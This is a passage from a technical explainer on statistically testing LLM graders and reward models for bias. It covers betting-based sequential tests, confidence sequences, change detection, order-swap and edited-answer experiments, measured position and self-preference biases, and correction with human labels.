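The outcomes don't have to be independent or identically distributed. This makes no difference when there are only two possible outcomes and the conditional mean is one half, because that already implies independent fair tosses, but it matters for other kinds of record. For example, if the grader can declare a tie and the tester scores ties as 0.5, the test remains valid even if ties cluster or become more common over time. A tester can also test whether a grader's chance of passing an answer ever exceeds 80%.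 With m = 0.8 and bets only on a pass, the gambler loses money or breaks even on average as long as each chance is 80% or less, even if it varies from answer to answer.

In the two-slot test, the coin flips guarantee a conditional mean of one half for an unbiased grader, as long as the gambler doesn't know how the coin landed when she bets. She may read the question and both answers first. The guarantee also holds if the tester chooses the next question based on earlier verdicts. A gambler who bets by subject can profit from slot preferences that differ between subjects and cancel out in the overall count.

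She can also bet on streaks. Under the null hypothesis, each verdict after the first goes to the same slot as the previous one with probability one half. The 21-verdict record contains 15 repeats and 5 changes, so if she staked 40% of her wealth on a repeat each time, she would finish with 1.4^15 × 0.6^5 = 12.1 units. This is some evidence that the order is not random, but an alarm requires 20 units. She must choose this kind of bet before seeing the record. To bet on both slots and repeats, she can divide her starting money between the two games and add up the proceeds.

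### How much to bet

A poor choice of stakes doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, but it can ruin the test's power. If a grader picks the first slot 60% of the time, and 600 of 1,000 verdicts go to the first slot, the gambler who always stakes 40% ends with a wealth of 1.4^600 × 0.6^400, or about 0.09. She won more bets than she lost, but a 40% loss more than cancels a 40% gain. Her break-even point is a first-slot rate of 60.3%. Near that point her wealth has no upward trend, and an alarm can come only from a lucky stretch. Against a grader with a rate of 55%, she has only about a 20% chance of ever reaching 20 units.

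With a stake of 20%, the same 1,000 verdicts would give her over 500 million units, and she would reach 20 units after about 150 verdicts. This stake matches a 60% first-slot rate, just as 40% matches a 70% rate. But 20% is too much for a grader with a 51% rate, and she would lose money with either stake if the grader favours the second slot.

Since the tester doesn't know the bias in advance, the stake should follow the record. A simple method is to estimate the first-slot rate from the earlier verdicts and bet as if the estimate were true. If the first slot has won k of n comparisons, let the estimate be (k + 1)/(n + 2). It starts at one half, so the first bet is zero. The wealth after n comparisons then has an exact formula:

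wealth = 2^n / [(n + 1) × C(n, k)]

If the first eight verdicts all favor the same slot, whichever it is, the gambler has 256/9 ≈ 28 units and the test ends. On the record of 21 verdicts, this gambler would finish with 0.47 units.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses online Newton step, an adaptive method from machine learning. The method also starts with a bet of zero. After each outcome, it moves the bet in the direction that would have produced more wealth. The moves become smaller as outcomes accumulate, and the stake never exceeds half the gambler's wealth. Bets can be negative, so the method can detect a preference for either slot.

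The method comes with a lower limit on the wealth for every possible record. If S is the number of first-slot wins minus the number of second-slot wins after t comparisons, the wealth is at least

(1/t) × exp(S² / (8t))

For a constant preference, S grows in proportion to t, so the exponential eventually grows faster than the factor 1/t shrinks. The test therefore eventually detects any constant preference, however small.

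Chugg and colleagues also prove a limit on how long this takes on average. They write Δ for the difference between the mean scores of two groups. In the two-slot test, Δ is the difference between the two slots' win rates, so it is 0.2 for a 60–40 preference. If τ is the number of comparisons until an alarm, then up to a constant factor,

E[τ] ≲ (1/Δ²) × log(1/(Δ²α))

Halving Δ from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies the right-hand side by about five when α is 5%. No test can improve on this rate by more than a factor of about log(1/Δ²) in the worst case. The formula shows how the average number of comparisons scales but does not predict its value, because the explicit constants in the proof guarantee only an average below about 23,000 when Δ is 0.2.

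A test that detects every preference will also flag ones too small to matter. To avoid this, Chugg and colleagues allow a tolerance ε and subtract it from each outcome before calculating the payoff. Two gamblers bet in opposite directions, and the test reports bias when either gambler's wealth reaches the alarm threshold of 2/α. With an ε of 0.02, first-slot rates between 49% and 51% count as unbiased.

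A sequential test can still report bias when the record ends without an alarm, for example because the budget ran out. The tester draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and reports bias if the wealth is at least U/α. With an α of 5% and a final wealth of 8, the tester reports bias with probability 40%. The overall false-alarm rate still doesn't exceed α, but the tester may do this only once and can't collect more data afterwards.

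### Betting against repeated permutation tests

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* tests models that predict loan defaults, public insurance coverage and health insurance risk, to see whether each gives two groups the same average prediction. The averages differed by 0.034 for the loan model and 0.09 for the public coverage model. To create a fair model for comparison, Chugg and colleagues added this difference to the predictions for the group with the lower average. They ran each test 300 times on the fair model and 300 times on the unfair one.

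The alternative to betting was a permutation test run after every batch of data. Without a correction for repeated looks, it produced far too many false alarms. In a few cases it detected the unfair model sooner than betting did, but only at settings where it also flagged the fair model more than half the time. With a correction that halves the permitted false-alarm rate for each new batch, the permutation test was slower than betting. Betting stayed within its permitted false-alarm rate and almost always detected the unfair model earliest for a given rate of false alarms.

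In another experiment, the researchers switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps. Betting was still faster than the corrected permutation tests. The permutation tests' false-alarm rate now often exceeded the permitted maximum, because not every order of the data is equally likely once the model has changed.

A proof supports the claim that betting limits false alarms, but the evidence that it detects bias quickly is more limited. Betting was compared with a correction that halves the significance threshold at each batch, which is severe because a 5% test has a threshold of 0.16% by the fifth batch. The researchers did not compare betting with other sequential tests, and a plan with a fixed number of looks would have been a stronger competitor.

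### Confidence sequences

A tester usually wants to know how large a preference is as well as whether it exists. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true rate with probability 95% at one sample size chosen in advance. If the tester recalculates it after every verdict, it will almost certainly exclude the true rate at some point. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size t, and the probability that all of them contain the true rate is 95%. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that the words "for all t" are inside the probability statement for a confidence sequence and outside it for ordinary intervals.

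Waudby-Smith and Ramdas construct a confidence sequence by betting. They imagine a separate game for every possible mean m between 0 and 1. Each game starts with one unit of wealth, and its bets are fair if m is the true mean. At any time, the confidence sequence contains every m whose game has not yet reached a wealth of 1/α. The sequence excludes the true mean only if wealth in a fair game reaches 1/α, which has a probability of at most α by Ville's inequality.

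For the gambler who estimates the rate as (k + 1)/(n + 2), the calculation is short. A rate m stays in the sequence as long as the probability of exactly k first-slot wins in n comparisons, given m, is greater than α/(n + 1). The table compares the result with an ordinary interval when the first slot has won 60% of the time:

| Comparisons | Ordinary 95% interval | 95% confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
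| 100 | 50% to 69% | 44% to 75% |
| 1,000 | 57% to 63% | 54% to 65% |

A confidence sequence is wider than an ordinary interval because it must remain valid whenever someone looks at the data. The extra width shrinks as data accumulate but never disappears. An ordinary interval narrows in proportion to 1/√n, while the law of the iterated logarithm prevents a confidence sequence from narrowing faster than √(ln ln n / n). Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, construct sequences that achieve this rate without assuming a particular distribution for the data. Companies that run online experiments sometimes use approximate versions based on the normal curve, which are easier to apply but have no exact guarantee for small samples.

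### Several streams at once

A developer may monitor a grader separately on ten subjects, such as programming and history. If each subject has its own gambler with a threshold of 20, the ten together raise too many false alarms, as ten separate tests at the 5% level would. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which raises every threshold to k/α for k streams, or 200 for ten streams at α = 0.05.

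*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares this with other ways to combine the gamblers' wealth. The tester can average the amounts over all streams, multiply them together, or use a balanced test, which adds half the average to half the product. Each combined figure must reach 1/α. Two invented examples with ten streams show the differences. The table divides the largest wealth by ten in the Bonferroni row, so every row has the same threshold of 20.

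| Method | Every stream has 2 units | One has 500, the others 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.2 | 50 |
| Average | 2 | 50.5 |
| Product | 1,024 | 0.98 |
| Balanced | 513 | 25.7 |

Multiplying the gamblers' results combines weak evidence from every subject into very strong evidence, but small losses by nine gamblers can offset a large gain by one. Averaging can detect the one large gain but doesn't accumulate weak evidence across subjects. The balanced test gives an alarm in both examples.

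Bharti and colleagues prove limits on the average waiting time that follow this pattern. When only one stream is biased, the waiting time for the Bonferroni, average and balanced tests grows with the logarithm of k, while the limit for the product test grows like k ln k. When all streams are biased, the product and balanced tests cut the part of the waiting time that depends on α by a factor of k. The rest doesn't shrink in the same way, because each gambler still needs time to learn which way to bet.

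In a simulation with 250 streams and an α of 1%, when only a few streams were biased, the other three tests raised an alarm within 1,000 steps but the product test did not. With 30% of the streams biased, all four tests took similar times. With 75% biased, the product and balanced tests were fastest, usually within 50 steps. The researchers also tested a medical image model on ten kinds of image. Its predictions were off by at least 5 percentage points on average for eight of the ten, and the product and balanced tests were again fastest. After the researchers corrected the predictions for every kind except colon endoscopy, the Bonferroni and average tests were fastest, and the balanced test was nearly as fast.

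The product has a further weakness for graders, because it is a fair game only if the streams are independent. If a developer scores the same verdicts for two biases and the two streams turn out to be identical, a gambler who stakes 40% in both would see the product change by a factor of 1.96 or 0.36 with each verdict. With an unbiased grader, the product would then grow by an average of 16% per verdict, and the limit on false alarms would no longer hold. Averaging the streams instead of multiplying them remains valid however they depend on each other. The balanced test contains the product, so it also requires independent streams.

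An alarm from the average, product or balanced test shows that at least one stream is biased, but not which one. The Bonferroni correction flags each individual stream that reaches k/α as biased.

### Detecting a change

The tests so far treat the record as a whole, so a long unbiased period makes a later bias harder to detect. Suppose the first 100 comparisons split 50–50, and then an update makes the grader choose the first slot every time. The gambler who bets on the overall average has lost most of her money by the hundredth comparison. She then needs 38 first-slot verdicts in a row to reach 20 units, compared with eight in a row if the bias had been there from the start.

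CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, solves this by letting the gambler start again with one unit whenever she has less than that. If L is the factor for the latest verdict, 1.4 or 0.6 in this example, the rule is

new value = L × max(previous value, 1)

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds a new gambler with one unit before every verdict and follows their total wealth:

new value = L × (previous value + 1)

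With an alarm threshold of 1,000, CUSUM reports a change after at most 21 first-slot verdicts in a row, and Shiryaev–Roberts after at most 17, no matter how long the grader was unbiased before then.

With unlimited restarts, these procedures will eventually raise a false alarm, so testers control the average time until it happens rather than the probability that it ever does, which Ville's inequality bounds. Shin and colleagues define an e-detector as a non-negative process whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of outcomes up to that time, as long as nothing has changed. The total wealth of the Shiryaev–Roberts gamblers meets this condition because each brings one unit and none can expect to gain. If the alarm sounds when the e-detector reaches 1/α, its value at that moment is at least 1/α, so the expected number of outcomes until a false alarm is also at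 least 1/α. A threshold of 1,000 therefore gives an average of at least 1,000 comparisons between false alarms.

For a grader that makes 2,000 comparisons a day, a threshold of 1,000 could still produce two false alarms a day. A threshold of 60,000 guarantees an average of at least 30 days between false alarms, and the delay in detecting a real change grows only with the logarithm of the threshold. If a grader's first-slot rate changes from 50% to 70%, a gambler who stakes 40% of their money on each comparison needs about 84 comparisons to turn one unit into 1,000, and about 134 to turn it into 60,000.

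When the distributions before and after the change are both known, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given average time between false alarms. E-detectors also work when the tester knows much less. Shin and colleagues applied one to the point differences in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no difference exceeded 80 points and that the team's average difference was at most −1 before the change. With a threshold of 1,000, the detector signaled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned.

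A threshold of 1/α can be needlessly high for CUSUM. If the slot order is randomised, the tester knows how an unbiased grader behaves and can find a lower threshold by simulation. If the baseline is unknown or shifting, Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts version with a threshold of 1/α. At the same threshold, this version never raises an alarm later than CUSUM.

One can instead limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm by giving later gamblers less and less starting money, so that the total never exceeds one unit. The detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the time at which the change occurs, because the gamblers who arrive just before a late change have very little to bet with.

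### The price in power

Wald's test needs fewer comparisons on average because the tester knows the size of the bias and can stop early in favour of either hypothesis. A tester who wants to stop only for bias, with no deadline, has lower power at any given sample size than a fixed-length test of that size. The 59-win rule from the first section, for a fixed 100 comparisons, has 62% power against a grader with a first-slot rate of 60%. A gambler who stakes 20%, the best constant stake against this grader, has only about a 40% chance of reaching 20 units within 100 comparisons. If she hasn't reached 20 by then, she can continue, whereas a tester who extends the fixed-length test after seeing the result loses its guarantee on false positives.

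The gambler needs more comparisons when the bias is unknown. If the first slot wins exactly 60% of the time, a gambler who estimates the rate reaches 20 units after about 280 comparisons, compared with 150 for one who stakes 20% from the start. A two-sided sign test of fixed length needs about 195 comparisons for 80% power against the same grader. However, the tester has to guess the size of the bias to choose the sample size, and a wrong guess means collecting too few comparisons or more than necessary.

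Tests that may stop at any time lose much of their power because they reserve part of the permitted false-alarm rate for looks that may never happen. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) illustrates this with 10,000 simulated comparisons of two identical versions of a product. The false-alarm rate of repeated ordinary tests approached 100%. A group-sequential test, which spreads its permitted 5% over the period up to a fixed end date, reached exactly 5% by that date. Two tests without an end date stayed below 5%. A developer who will definitely stop after 1,000 comparisons can therefore gain power by using a group-sequential test, but a grader in daily use has no final comparison by which to use the full 5%.

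## Controlled comparisons with swapped and edited answers

When a coin flip decides the order of two answers, an unbiased grader will pick the first one half the time on average, but differences in quality still add noise to the results. In a paired experiment, the grader judges the same material twice with one feature changed. Quality cancels out within each pair because it is the same both times, so the null hypothesis is that the change makes no systematic difference.

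### Swapping the order

Suppose a grader compares 200 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. In 140 pairs, it picks the same answer both times. In the other 60, its choice changes with the order. It picks whichever answer comes first in 42 of these pairs, and whichever comes second in 18.

The 140 consistent pairs don't show which slot the grader favours, because each slot won once. The 60 changed pairs do. An unbiased grader whose verdicts are partly random will also change its mind, but equally often in each direction. If it chooses X with probability p in either order, and the two verdicts are independent, then

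P(first slot wins twice) = p × (1 − p)

P(second slot wins twice) = (1 − p) × p

These are equal for every value of p, so each changed pair is a fair coin flip under the null hypothesis. The tester can apply the sign test to the changed pairs alone, which statisticians call the exact McNemar test:

p-value = 2 × [C(60, 42) + C(60, 43) + … + C(60, 60)] / 2^60 ≈ 0.0027

Across all 200 pairs, the estimated bias is (42 − 18)/200, meaning an answer is 12 percentage points more likely to win when it comes first. The first slot won 224 of the 400 verdicts, or 56%. If the grader had instead judged 400 different pairs once each, in random order, the same 224 wins would give a p-value of about 0.02. Pairing makes the evidence stronger because the 140 consistent pairs no longer add noise.

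The test also works sequentially. The gambler bets on each changed pair and ignores the rest. If she estimates the first-slot rate from earlier changed pairs, as in the previous section, she has 20.4 units after these 60, just enough to report bias at an α of 5%.

As in the coin-flip test, opposite preferences on different questions can cancel out and leave an even split among the changed pairs. If the grader always gives the same verdict for the same input, order affected the verdict on every changed pair. If its verdicts vary, the tester can repeat some comparisons in the same order and check whether swapping the answers changes the verdict more often than repeating the comparison does.

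### Edited answers and reward models

A reward model scores one answer at a time, so there may be no order to swap. The tester can edit the answer instead, for example by adding a paragraph that repeats what the answer has already said, and subtract the original's reward from the edited copy's. The arbitrary zero point of the rewards cancels in this difference, d. A paired t-test then checks whether the mean difference is zero:

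t = mean of d / (standard deviation of d / √n)

With 100 answers, a mean difference of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, t is 2.0 and the p-value is just under 5%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a padded copy that scores 0.3 higher has a 57% probability of being preferred.

A betting test can't use these differences directly. If the gambler multiplies her wealth by 1 + λd with λ = 0.5, a difference of −3 multiplies it by −0.5 and leaves her in debt. The proof of Ville's inequality requires that her wealth never fall below zero. If no difference can exceed B in size, any stake with |λ| up to 1/B meets this requirement, but most reward models have no such limit.

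Whatever the stake, no test can distinguish a mean difference of zero from a positive one without some assumption about extreme differences. Suppose an edit raises the reward by 0.1 for 999 of 1,000 answers and lowers it by 99.9 for the remaining one. The mean difference is zero, but half of all random samples of 500 of these answers miss the exception and look exactly as they would if the edit raised every reward by 0.1. The t-test also makes an assumption about extreme differences, because it relies on the sample mean being roughly normal.

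One solution is to record only the sign of each difference, with +1 if the edited copy scores higher, −1 if it scores lower and 0 for a tie. Another is to clip the differences, replacing anything above 2 with 2 and anything below −2 with −2. The tester must choose the limit before seeing the data and draw the answers at random.

Both solutions change the null hypothesis. The sign version tests whether the edited copy wins as often as it loses, and the clipped version tests whether the mean clipped difference is zero. In the example with one extreme loss, the sign version would show a preference for edited copies even though the mean difference is zero. That result is right if a developer uses the reward model to pick the better of two answers, because only the sign affects the choice. If training uses the rewards themselves, large differences matter as well, and the tester should examine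 the extremes separately.

### Items, not calls

A deterministic reward model gives an answer the same reward every time, so scoring it again adds no evidence. Suppose a tester scores 50 pairs of original and edited answers nine times each and treats the results as 450 independent observations. The mean and standard deviation of the score differences barely change, but √n triples, so a t-statistic of 1.0 becomes about 3.0 and the p-value falls from 0.32 to 0.003.

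Repeated calls on the same item invalidate a betting test even faster. After one call, the gambler knows how the later ones will turn out. If she bets 40% of her money on the same sign ten times, a single item turns one unit into 1.4^10, or about 29, and the test reports bias. The sample size is therefore the number of items, not the number of calls.

Repeated calls do help with a grader whose verdicts vary, but only up to a point. With n items and k calls per item,

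variance of the mean = (variance between items)/n + (variance between calls)/(n × k)

More calls per item shrink only the second term. If the two variances are equal, scoring twice as many items once each is as precise as calling the grader infinitely many times on each original item. Answers to the same question, or several edits of one answer, may resemble each other, so it is safest to average their scores and count the question once.

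Yagubyan did this with 29 questions, using 50 comparisons per question from each of two graders. GPT-4o-mini chose the first slot in most comparisons on 21 questions (p = 0.024), and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 (p = 0.458). If a tester had instead treated all 1,450 verdicts as independent and 59% had favored the first slot, GPT-4.1-mini's p-value would have been below one in a billion. When each question was tested separately, each grader showed a significant slot preference on 24 of the 29, so GPT-4.1-mini's total was probably fairly even because it preferred the first slot on some questions and the second on others.

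### Position bias in current graders

The largest recent comparison comes from Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026 they had 21 graders from nine providers judge the 2,391 pairs of MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot answers, in both orders. They measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%:

| Grader | Distance from 50%, in percentage points |
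|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 |

If the pairs were independent, chance would rarely produce a distance above about 1.5 points, so the first two graders show no clear bias and the last five do. Before running the newest models, Norman and colleagues predicted that three reasoning models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, would all stay below 5 points, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

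Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B also had test–retest reliability above 0.95, meaning they almost always gave the same verdict on repeats of the same input. A tester who checked only for consistency would have rated them among the best.

A grader's bias on one set of answers does not reliably predict its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from 50% on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that, on summaries of news articles, the same model chose the second slot in both orders for 794 pairs and the first slot in both orders for one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38 (McNemar p ≈ 0.005). For GPT-4o-mini, they were 273 and 27, a strong preference for the second slot, although Yagubyan found that this model preferred the first.

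Differences in the prompts and the material may explain part of this. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. A developer should therefore run the swap test with the prompt the grader will use and the kind of answers it will grade.

### Do graders favour their own answers?

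Self-preference is harder to test because a grader's own answers may be better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared ten graders' ratings of material that they or other models had selected. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 rated their own selections significantly higher, while Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated theirs significantly lower. But most graders gave strong selectors high ratings, and weak selectors gave even themselves low ratings. After adjusting statistically for quality, the study found no significant self-preference overall, though the graders varied considerably.

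In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions that a grader had answered wrongly and measured how often it voted for its own answer over a better one. They then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured the rate again. A grader that can't solve a problem may vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it, so they counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference. They used a paired t-test to check whether this difference was above zero.

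On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 33.5% of the vote on average, 7.6 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Without that comparison, the 33.5% would look like strong self-preference. On a set of general instructions, Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers 43.5%, 22.9 points more than it gave comparable answers by other models. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this comparison as a control, about half of the results lost statistical significance.

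Another design keeps the answer fixed and changes the grader. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which concerns medical questions, every grader ranked its own answer higher than outside graders did. The effect remained after adjusting for position and each grader's generosity, and revealing who wrote each answer reduced it by only about 8%. This design rules out differences in answer quality as the cause, but a grader may value the qualities it puts into its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* therefore calls the effect an affinity for a model's own output and doesn't claim that graders recognise themselves.

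Graders can also favour answers from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests for this with a fully crossed design, in which a panel of graders scores a common set of answers but no grader scores its own. Suppose grader A gives its own family's answers an average of 8 and family B's answers an average of 7, while grader B gives both families an average of 7. A's one-point gap could reflect quality, but B scores the two families equally on the same answers. The difference between the two graders' gaps, one point, measures how closely their preferences align with model family.

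### Measured biases in reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models near the top of a public ranking and an older one, DeBERTa. To test for length bias, the researchers prepared three answers to each of a set of school maths problems: a wrong one averaging 184 words, a correct one averaging 171, and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477. A reward model without length bias should rank the correct answer above the wrong one just as often when the correct answer is padded.

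All five models failed this test, but in different directions. DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answers were short and much better when they were padded. Several newer models did worse with the padded answers, probably because their developers overcorrected when curating the training data to remove the preference for long answers. A tester who checked only for that preference would have passed these newer models.

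When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average, and they often scored a confident wrong answer above a hesitant correct one. The position of the correct option in a multiple-choice list also affected the results, with deviations of 2 to 28%. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model had got right, the models agreed with the suggestion in 24 to 63% of cases.

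Fein and colleagues reduced the length, hesitation and position biases by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal activations. Accuracy on a general benchmark barely changed, from 70.1% to between 69.3% and 70.1%. The method failed for agreement with users, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without harming agreement with right ones or causing other problems. These results do not establish whether a bias stays away once a model is trained against the corrected rewards.

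*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* examines five style features: length, paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks and words repeated from the question. For each feature, it compares accuracy on pairs where the better answer has more of the feature and pairs where it has less. The reward model FsfairX was right 95.1% of the time when the better answer was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. These are different pairs, not edited copies, so the second group might just be harder. However, two other reward models had gaps of about one point or less on the same pairs, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain FsfairX's 17-point gap.

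The researchers looked for neurons whose activity rose or fell with each feature and fixed them, fewer than 2% of all neurons, at their median values. For FsfairX, both accuracies rose by about 0.1 points and the gap stayed at 17.2 points. A simple length penalty cut the gap to 8.3 points but lowered accuracy when the better answer was longer. Evidently, neurons that correlate with length do not necessarily cause a length bias.

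### Searching for unknown shortcuts

The tests described so far require someone to suspect a particular bias. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for biases, mainly in text classifiers, which sort texts into categories. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The method then tests whether each pattern occurs with a label more often than expected by chance.

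On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the search produced 172 distinct patterns, and with three possible labels that makes 516 tests. At the 5% level, about 26 would be significant even if no pattern mattered. Ravuru and Srivastava use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which works as follows for m tests:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × α/m.
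3. Report the k patterns with the smallest p-values.

With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.30 and an α of 5%, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure reports the first four patterns. A Bonferroni correction would use a threshold of 0.01 for all five and report only the first. However, the procedure gives a weaker guarantee than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, not the probability of making any false finding. The standard proof of this guarantee also requires tests that are independent or positively related. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore test every surviving pattern again on examples they had set aside.

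A model may not use a pattern in its decisions, even if the pattern is real in the data. To test whether it does, the method uses one language model to remove the pattern from a text with as few changes as possible. The program that detects the pattern checks that it is gone, and a second language model checks that the text's meaning still fits the label. A paired t-test then compares the classifier's predictions before and after the edit. Of ten patterns, the classifier BERT relied on nine and its successor RoBERTa on six, and neither relied on the pattern with the strongest link to a label. In a control experiment on film reviews, words such as "excellent" predicted the label well, but removing them had no significant effect on the classifier.

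For reward models, Ravuru and Srivastava carried out only the search, not the experiment. In RewardBench2, a reward model benchmark, they found links between human preference labels and length, headings and other formatting. The strongest link was with apologetic refusals on the safety questions. Refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, so this link may reflect quality rather than a shortcut. The links show only what a reward model could learn from such data.

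### When an edit changes quality

A significant difference shows that the grader responds to the edit, but that response may be justified. Padding can make an answer tedious, a citation can make it more credible, and a rewrite by a language model may introduce mistakes. If the edit changes quality as well as style, even an ideal grader would fail the test.

Swapping the order avoids this problem because the text of both answers stays the same. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach to test other cues in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. They had seven graders score answers to 4,500 questions from 1 to 10, with and without seven kinds of cue. Four kinds leave the answer unchanged and add a label or note, such as "GPT-2:" at the start or a claim that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful. Two others involve rewriting the answer, and people confirmed that this had not changed its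 quality. Unfavourable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and by up to 0.94 for the other graders, while favourable cues had little effect on average.

Testing a cue in both directions helps separate the effect of its meaning from the effect of adding any text. With Llama 3.1 8B as the grader, the note about dissatisfied reviewers lowered the score by 1.56 points. A note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful should have raised the score, but lowered it by about 0.46 points. Roughly 1.1 points of the first drop therefore depend on what the note claims. That effect is a bias if the grader's task is to judge the answer itself, but it may not be under other instructions, since earlier reviews would be useful evidence if they were genuine.

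Fein and colleagues deal with the objection by comparing correct answers with wrong ones. A reader may reasonably prefer a short correct answer to a padded one, but on a maths problem neither should lose to a wrong answer. This method works only where someone can verify correctness.

Testers can also check the edits. In an audit of 100 edits that had passed the automatic checks in *UNMASK*, 94 still fitted their original label. The other six could have shifted the classifier's average prediction by at most 6 percentage points, if each had moved its own prediction by the full 100. The patterns that BERT relied on produced average shifts of about 7 to 15 points, so bad edits could account for most of the smallest shift but less than half of the largest. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), two language models rated the edits above 9 out of 10 on average, compared with about 2 to 4 for random changes.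 These ratings are weaker evidence than a human audit because the language models may share the biases under test.

A rewrite can also change features it wasn't meant to, such as grammar or tone. *RATE* (2024) corrects for this by rewriting twice. Suppose a long answer has a reward of 2.0, a shortened rewrite has 1.1, and a second rewrite that restores the length has 1.6. Comparing the original with the short version suggests that length adds 0.9 to the reward. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0.5, and the other 0.4 comes from the rewriting itself. The correction works as long as both rewrites introduce similar unintended changes. It doesn't help if the intended change itself affects quality, as when a longer answer explains more. Human labels for both versions can show whether people also see a difference in quality.

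### What bias-bounded evaluation guarantees

Feuer and colleagues propose to limit the effect of a bias instead of testing for it. Their bias-bounded evaluation starts from a fixed batch of answers and a chosen way of making random edits, such as reformatting. The tester edits one randomly chosen answer, has the grader score the batch again and measures how far the scores move. Repeating this gives the root-mean-square movement, S. The method then adds random noise to the scores before release, and it may first shrink them towards a central value. The guarantee is

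P(released scores for the original and edited batches differ by more than τ) ≤ δ

where the tester chooses the tolerance τ and the failure probability δ.

The proof splits the tolerance into two parts, one for the edit and one for the noise. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that an edit moves the scores by more than a is at most S²/a². The noise must then fit into the remaining τ − a. If each part may use half of δ, the method requires

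τ > S × √(2/δ)

When τ is 0.5 and δ is 1%, S must be below 0.035. If S is ten times that limit, the tester has to shrink the scores to less than a tenth of their original spread.

The proof sets a maximum for the noise but no minimum, so the guarantee would hold even with no noise. It comes from scores that change little, either because the grader is stable or because the tester has shrunk them. Shrinking the scores reduces true differences between answers by the same factor as the bias, so a tolerance of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing how widely the released scores spread.

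In experiments with four graders on a benchmark of 500 questions, the released scores kept a correlation of 61 to 99% with the original rankings, but those rankings may themselves have been biased.

The guarantee covers one batch and the chosen kind of edit. It extends to an unknown bias only if that bias moves the scores no more than the measured edits do. The tester estimates S from a limited number of edits, and if the estimate is too low, the true failure probability can exceed δ. Feuer and colleagues make no claim about accuracy, and a uniformly lenient grader has an S of zero and so meets any tolerance.

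## Checking a grader against human labels and locating drift

Paired tests cannot detect a grader that is equally lenient with every answer. Detecting this leniency requires labels from outside the grader, usually people's verdicts on some of the same answers. People have time to label only a small share of the answers a grader scores, so testers use the labelled answers to correct the grader's average score across all the answers.

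### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose people have sorted some answers into good and bad. The grader's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of bad answers that it fails. If a share θ of all answers is good, the grader's pass rate is

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the corrected share of good answers:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

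The error-prone grader from the first section has a q₁ of 0.9, a q₀ of 0.7 and a pass rate of 84%, so the formula gives 0.54/0.6 = 90%, the true share of good answers. The denominator is the difference between the grader's pass rates on good and bad answers. It is zero for a grader that passes everything, so no correction can recover θ in that case.

Dividing by 0.6 also magnifies any error in the other figures. Suppose the tester estimated the two rates from 100 good and 100 bad answers, and the grader then judged 10,000 new ones. The corrected share would have a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, almost all of it from uncertainty about the sensitivity. If people instead labelled a random 200 of the new answers and the tester used only those labels, the standard error would be 2.1 points.

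*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* finds that the corrected grader is more precise than human labels alone only for some combinations of sensitivity, specificity and θ. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are equal, the grader scores a very large number of new answers, and the human labels are split evenly between good and bad. If half the new answers are good, both rates must exceed about 85% for the corrected grader to be more precise than the same number of human labels on randomly chosen answers. If nine in ten are good, both must exceed about 95%.

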